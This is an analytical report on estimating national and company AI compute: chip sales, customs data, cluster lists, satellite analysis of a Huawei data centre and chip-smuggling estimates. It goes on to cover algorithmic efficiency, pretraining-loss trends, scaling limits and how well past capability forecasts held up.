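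## What do chips and data centres show that model records miss?

Analysts can also compare countries by counting AI chips and the data centres that house them. Chips are harder to hide than training runs, because manufacturers report their sales, customs offices record shipments, and satellites photograph data centres. By most hardware counts, the United States has five to ten times China's computing capacity. That lead is smaller than the gap between the two countries' largest known training runs, which was about 13-fold in mid-2025.

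### Located, owned, used or spent on training

A country's computing capacity can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, the chips its developers use, or the computation those developers use for training. Suppose the American company Oracle owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to China's ByteDance. The chips count for Malaysia by location, for the United States by ownership and for China by use. If ByteDance uses the chips only to run finished models, the chips add nothing to any country's training compute.

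The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may beat the H100 at running trained models. The unit probably overstates what Huawei's chips deliver in practice, because the company's less mature software leaves more of their speed unused.

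Ownership is a poor guide to which developers have the most computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates use at the end of 2025 from the developers' statements about electrical power, financial filings and its own study of data centres:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
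| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic ranks third of the five in computing power, although none of its models is among the seven largest with a known compute figure. xAI had the least, yet its Grok 4 was the largest known training run until September 2026.

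Most of this capacity does not go into the training runs that model databases record. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and experiments took up most of the research half. If each H100e performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, as Meta's chips did when training Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed the GPT-6 Astra training run in about 16 days.

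### Sales and company accounts

The most complete hardware counts start with the companies that sell chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its inputs as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. Epoch AI uses these to estimate how many chips of each type a vendor has delivered, and converts the totals to H100e. It then assigns the chips to owners, using press reports of large purchases and what vendors tell investors about their customers. When evidence is limited, it gives each input a range and runs thousands of simulations to get an interval.

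By this method, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sales figures may include chips months before they are running in a data centre, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The breakdown is also incomplete because it assigns a significant minority of the compute to "Other" customers, outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. For China, the method counts chips made for the Chinese market and chips made by Chinese companies, but not smuggled chips. It also ignores location, so it counts a chip that Microsoft installs in Europe as American.

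### Customs records

Customs records are better for showing where chips are. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so most shipments can be traced from there. China's own chips may never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds them from production data.

Epoch AI used this method for its October 2026 figures, in which the United States has 72% of the compute added since 2022 and China has about 10%. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

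Chips are hard to trace because they often travel inside servers and through third countries, whose records may not agree. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mislabelled shipments could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in how the two countries classify goods. The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the value per unit of compute in the largest smuggling case.

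### Lists of computing clusters

A third method is to list the clusters themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through web searches, company announcements and existing rankings. Each system had AI chips on a single campus and, when it started up, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. The share of performance held by companies rather than governments and universities rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

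The list also shows that the performance of the ten leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with more chips and faster chips each contributing a factor of 1.6. In March 2025 the largest system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts.

The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Pilz and colleagues think the country shares are still broadly representative, but that depends on coverage being similar across countries. If the list included 20% of American capacity but 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be 2.5 to 1 instead of the list's 5 to 1. With the coverage rates reversed, it would be 10 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster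 data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Satellite images can fill some of these gaps. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is about a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The images show the cooling equipment on the roofs, but not the chips. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use.

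| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI buildings | Dense cooling equipment on the roof | Four buildings |
| Estimate their power capacity | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the area | 216 MW |
| Leave out the building not yet running | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | 170 MW |
| Work out which chips are inside | Huawei's chip sales four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
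| Convert to a common unit | Each chip's peak speed | 81,000 H100e |

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it had far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers produce more than ten times as much heat per rack as average ones. They checked whether a building was running by looking for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a local government announcement dated the fourth building's completion filing to about 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers.

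The 90% interval is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The least certain step is probably the choice of chips, since it relies on the assumption that Huawei fills its own buildings with whatever it was selling at the time. As a check, the estimate implies that this campus holds about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips ever sold, which is plausible for a flagship site.

Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

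Horinger's capacity is still large compared with the training compute of any Chinese model in the records. At 400 trillion useful operations per second for each H100e, the campus could perform 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. This is nearly eight times the highest estimate for a Chinese model, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus. Even at the bottom of the interval, it would be more than three times that estimate. Lower utilisation on Huawei's chips would reduce these figures, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Either Chinese developers have trained larger models than those in the records, or they have used their biggest sites for other things. It may also be hard to keep so many Huawei chips working on one training run.

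### How much computing power China has

The best public breakdown of China's stock is ChinaTalk's, which adds up four sources of compute through 2025:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Overseas cloud rental | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
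| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The chips that China could legally import changed with American export rules. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its standard chips but had slower connections between chips. After the United States restricted those in October 2023, Nvidia switched to the H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but each is so weak that together they provide the equivalent of only 224,000 H100s, about half of all legally imported computing power.

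**Chinese companies' chips** come mostly from Huawei, which accounts for 78% of ChinaTalk's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. But these chips are only loosely "domestic", since a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei stockpiled both.

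Memory is now the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Half of them will probably use slower memory because China can't yet make enough fast memory. Nvidia's 2026 output will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made fast memory alone, that share could stay around 1% through 2028.

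Overseas rental is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and much of the capacity is in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none gave a figure, so its estimate combines a few known projects with a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

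The delay in sending data to and from China seems to be only a minor obstacle to using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects it is a serious one. A run inside one Malaysian data centre needs fast links between the chips in that building, and its connection to China matters very little. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out in ChinaTalk's comments.

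The estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range relative to its size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

The first method adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, about 90% of which comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI reduces the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then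 scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10 and 80% of smuggling has been detected, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion. The estimate is eight times higher if the detection rate is 10% than if it is 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The second method estimates black-market sales inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

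The two methods give similar answers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Both use some of the same cases, and the second borrows its structure from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate also starts from that number. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two methods narrows the interval, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range. New evidence can still change the estimates a lot. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

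Some of the disagreement is about units. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is only about a quarter higher than ChinaTalk's (466,000 against 378,000), but its H100e total is nearly 50% higher because it assumes that more of the chips were powerful recent models. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which fits both Epoch AI's chip count and ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e, although these are different amounts of computing power. None of this affects the broad judgement in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the export controls significantly.

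There are two rough checks on ChinaTalk's total. A companion article estimated it from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. A reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's comparable total, which excludes overseas rental, is 1.8 million. ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude.

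### Why the American lead is 5 to 1 or 12 to 1

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute vary mainly because they are based on different measures. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine.

| Source | United States to China | What it counts |
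|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 5 to 1 | Known clusters by location, early 2025 |
| Epoch AI, customs data | 7 to 1 | Compute added since 2022, by location, including China's own chips |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | "Compute capacity", November 2026 |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | National advantage in AI compute, October 2026 |

If China's share was still 10% in the first half of 2026, when the American share was 78%, the customs data would give an American-to-Chinese ratio of about 8 to 1.

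A single set of figures can produce nearly all of these ratios. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of it, or 15 million. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own production. The ratio then depends on what else counts as Chinese:

| China's compute includes | H100e | United States to China |
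|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and its own chips | 1.2 million | 12 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips as well, low estimate | 1.5 million | 10 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips as well, median | 1.9 million | 8 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips as well, high estimate | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips (median) and overseas rental | 2.9 million | 5 to 1 |

The most defensible US-to-China ratio for chips inside each country at the end of 2025 is about 8 to 1. For the compute that Chinese developers can use, 5 to 1 is closer. That ratio would be slightly lower if some of the chips they rent are among the 15 million counted as American. A ratio of 12 to 1 is hard to defend for China's total because it assumes no smuggling.

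National ratios are also a poor guide to how any two developers compare. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1, well below the national 9 to 1, probably because the American total is divided among at least five leading laboratories and many cloud customers. OpenAI alone used almost as much compute at the end of 2025 as all of China had within its borders. Lin Junyang estimates that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the upper end of that range is far above any of these counts.

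### How fast capacity is growing

Growth figures for hardware measure either the chips sold in a period or all existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The figures are compatible because the longer period includes the 2023 surge in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will slow to the same rate.

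Both figures measure arithmetic speed, which understates the growth in how much work the chips can do for some purposes. Epoch AI also estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

When capacity grows 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the latest 12 months make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than the world stock at the end of 2025. The ratio of US to Chinese capacity can therefore change within a year or two, and export policy directly affects it. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell Chinese customers the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. A million H200s would have raised China's end-of-2025 stock by about half and cut the ratio from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

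Hardware growth also limits how long training runs can keep growing at their historical rate. If the largest run grows by a factor of 5 each year and new capacity by a factor of 2.5, the run's share of the world's computing power will eventually double every year. This could continue for a while, because at the same 400 trillion operations per second, GPT-6 Astra's training took only about 0.4% of what the world's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year. Any one developer would reach its limit much sooner, since the same run would have taken about 4% of a year's work for OpenAI's own fleet.

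## How well do these trends forecast capability?

To forecast AI capability from these trends, a forecaster first projects the inputs, mainly training compute, and then estimates the capability they will produce. Projections of training compute have been fairly accurate a year or two ahead. Estimates of the resulting capability are much less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

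### How closely capability follows compute

Testing the translation requires a score that works across several generations of models. A single benchmark rarely does, since early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a similar calculation to individual maths questions:

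chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The factor a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives an ability score for each model, even when the models took different tests. On the ECI's scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130.

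*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, finds that capability rises over time even though the calculation uses no information about dates or compute. Training compute has risen too, but this is weak evidence of a close link between the two, since any two quantities that grow every year will correlate. Cases where compute and capability moved differently are more informative.

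OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Yet Epoch AI finds that the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was as large as the frontier's average improvement over a year.

In Epoch AI's ECI data, the best score rose 14 points in 11 months, from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) thought that, as of February 2026, no leading company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5, though they were very uncertain. The known record had only risen from Grok 3's 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. A forecast based on record training runs would have predicted very little progress in that year.

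### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a chart of capability against training compute. A better method, such as filtering the training data more carefully, moves the curve to the left, because a model needs less compute to reach any given level. If efficiency triples, a run of 10^25 FLOP gives the capability that used to take 3 × 10^25.

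In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, so efficiency was growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two estimates from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3 a year from the prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4.

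Other estimates are higher. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland finds that most measurements at fixed performance give 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, but his best guess is 6.3. Epoch AI's lead author on the 2024 estimate also told him informally that software's share of progress was higher than the published numbers implied, apparently because they omit post-training improvements.

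*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. For each level of capability on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. The weighted average of the slopes is a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year in the compute needed to reach a given level.

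| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 7.5 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| Lifland's best guess | 6.3× | 4.5 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | about 60× | 2 months |

A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, mostly drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of the compute. If the two models were equally capable, efficiency would seem to have grown at a rate of about 350-fold a year.

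The objection is convincing for the best methods, where a rate of 3 to 6 times a year is more plausible. But the higher figure is still useful for estimating how soon other developers can cheaply match a model that was expensive to train.

Compute and efficiency may also be less independent than these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which, over ten years, efficiency improved by more than four orders of magnitude (about 2.5 times a year) and compute grew by seven (about 5 times a year). But in the paper's own tests, most individual innovations gave small gains that were the same at any scale. Together, these gains amounted to less than tenfold, or roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute.

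Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help large models more than small ones. For example, a method might save half the compute on a small model and nine tenths on a large one. Developers get the full gain from such methods only if they keep scaling up, so slower compute growth would also slow efficiency growth. A forecast that holds efficiency growth constant while compute growth falls would therefore overestimate progress.

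Uncertainty about efficiency matters more than uncertainty about compute. Over three years, the difference between compute growing 4 and 5 times a year comes to a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 16 for efficiency growing 2.5 and 6.3 times a year.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer answers

Much of the recent progress came from training done after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these are ECI scores, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the 2025 pace.

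Some of the mismatch between training compute and capability comes from incomplete records. Compute would predict capability somewhat better if the records counted all of it, including the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI tested whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results up to a year after the data it was fitted to. For three of the measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted to the scores up to early 2024 would not have predicted either change.

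The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

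Distilled models also make the relation between compute and capability look weaker than it is, and algorithmic progress look faster, because the records normally leave out the teacher model's compute.

Longer answers can also raise a model's performance without more training, as Ord's comparison of inference and reinforcement learning showed. The size of the gain depends on the test. OpenAI's Pro models spend more computation on each answer, but o3-pro scored only 0.5 points above o3 on the ECI, and GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points above GPT-5.

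### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

Most of this evidence relies on outside estimates of compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published more direct evidence, a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this predictive performance is the key to understanding AI progress and that developers should adopt it as a common measure.

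Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and notes the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability of the correct next token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would score 1.39. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code.

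Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two line segments with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct token therefore rose by about 2% per year before the break and 17% after.

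If compute and efficiency grew steadily, scaling laws would predict that progress slows. In the equation from Hoffmann and colleagues, fivefold annual growth in compute, shared equally between parameters and data, shrinks the parameter term by 24% a year and the data term by 20%, so each year's improvement in loss is at least a fifth smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means either that something changed in 2026 or that progress had been unusually slow before.

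There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining progress had been slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president described the model finished around March 2026, when the line bends, as two years of research coming together. GPT-5.5 also scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall only regained a level OpenAI had reached in early 2025.

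If gw is right, part of the recent speed is temporary. But GPT-6.2 has since gone well beyond GPT-4.5, and an unreleased model has gone further still. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them. If that happens, efficiency could grow much faster. A few models released in less than a year are too little evidence to tell whether the steeper trend will last.

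The measurements are also open to doubt. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. The test sample is small, and newer models train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. The chart shows release dates instead of training compute, as Raschka notes, so outsiders can't use it to check how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

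In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how well loss predicts capability in 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. After Ivanov adjusted for the models' different tokens, a straight-line formula using only log-perplexity and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. The results barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which eases one of the doubts about OpenAI's chart.

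That is a close fit, though it is easier to achieve with models of such different sizes than with leading models that are all very large. Release date also mattered a lot. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% interval 35 to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

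The same weakness appears with OpenAI's own models. Their loss began falling seven times as fast in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, while capability tests often let a model reason at length.

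Even the break in capability trends has no agreed cause. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents speeding up AI research, but it could simply be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. Forecasters would expect further acceleration under the first explanation, but only a single increase in speed at each company under the second.

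### How far the inputs can grow

Training runs can keep growing 5 times a year while new capacity grows 2.5 times only if developers devote an ever larger share of their chips to a single run. OpenAI's starting point is about 4%, GPT-6 Astra's share of a year's work for the company's fleet at the end of 2025. If the fleet grows 2.5 times a year, the time until a single run reaches some maximum share is

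years = ln(maximum share / 4%) / ln(yearly growth of runs / 2.5)

The table also includes growth of 3.6 times a year, which is how fast the record actually rose between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Maximum share of a year's compute for one run | Runs grow 5× a year | Runs grow 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 25% | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 6.9 years |

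OpenAI spent about half its compute on serving customers in 2025, so a final training run that used the other half would leave nothing for experiments. A maximum of 25% is more realistic, and is already far above the share its final runs used in 2024. Under that limit, training runs could keep growing 5 times a year from September 2026 until about spring 2029, and after that only as fast as the company's total compute. That total has grown since the end of 2025, so the true starting share is lower than this estimate assumes, which might add another year.

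A developer can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used about 9% of them at the end of 2025. Doubling that share would allow fivefold growth to continue for one more year, but its competitors are also trying to increase their shares.

**Chip supply** could still surprise forecasters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would be 26% a quarter. But this is one type of chip in one quarter, and total sales have grown more steadily.

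Longer training runs can help for a while. The largest runs last about 100 days, and run length has recently grown 1.4 times a year. If efficiency grows 3 times a year, a developer does better to wait than to start a run longer than 8.6 months. Runs would reach that limit in just under three years at the recent growth rate. Faster algorithmic progress leaves less room for longer runs. With Lifland's figure of 6.3 times a year, the limit falls to 5.6 months.

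The supply of text is also limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the largest dataset grew 2.5 times a year from there, it would reach 300 trillion by about mid-2027. Developers can repeat good text or generate synthetic data, so the limit would constrain pretraining gradually rather than stop it on a particular date.

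AI developers may run short of money before they run short of training text. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If that grew 3.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for training costs, it would exceed $600 billion in 2028. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion in July 2026. Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but spending on this scale would require either several more years of such growth or investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

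Power constrains any single site. Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. That is ten times as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, and about 30 times the cost and power.

So far the projection is on track. Growth of 2.5 times a year from Colossus's 200,000 chips, counted as one H100 each, would give about 920,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. Colossus 2, now the largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million. But the hardest part of the projection is still ahead, because a single site's power would have to grow from hundreds of megawatts to 9 gigawatts in five years.

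If such a machine existed in early 2030, it would have the computing power of about 20 million H100s. At the useful speed Meta got from its chips, a 100-day run would use about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 73 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. To reach that level, training compute would have to grow about 3.4 times a year, well below 5 times a year. A developer could use more compute by training across several sites if the connections between them were fast enough.

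### The record of past forecasts

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year used data up to May 2024, so later models are a fair test of it. The largest model by then was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Extending the trend from there gives 4.5–6.4 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. It gives 2.3–4.2 × 10^27 for September 2026, which is 2.4 to 4.4 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The projection was very accurate about a year after the data ended, but after more than two years it was about a year ahead of actual training compute.

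Forecasts of capability have had larger errors. Most of the examples below come from Todd's October 2026 review, which scored forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The coding forecast for 2025 comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
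|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
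| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath but didn't expect models to reach 97% until 2030. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of success on the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, partly because Todd doubted that skill at problems with known answers would carry over to new ones.

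One of Todd's explanations is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. His other explanation is that low benchmark scores are misleading. In the S-shaped formula from the maths index, a rise from 2% to 32% takes the same increase in ability as a rise from 40% to 94%. Forecasters who had just watched a model go from 2% to 4% easily mistook that for slow progress, though the score had doubled.

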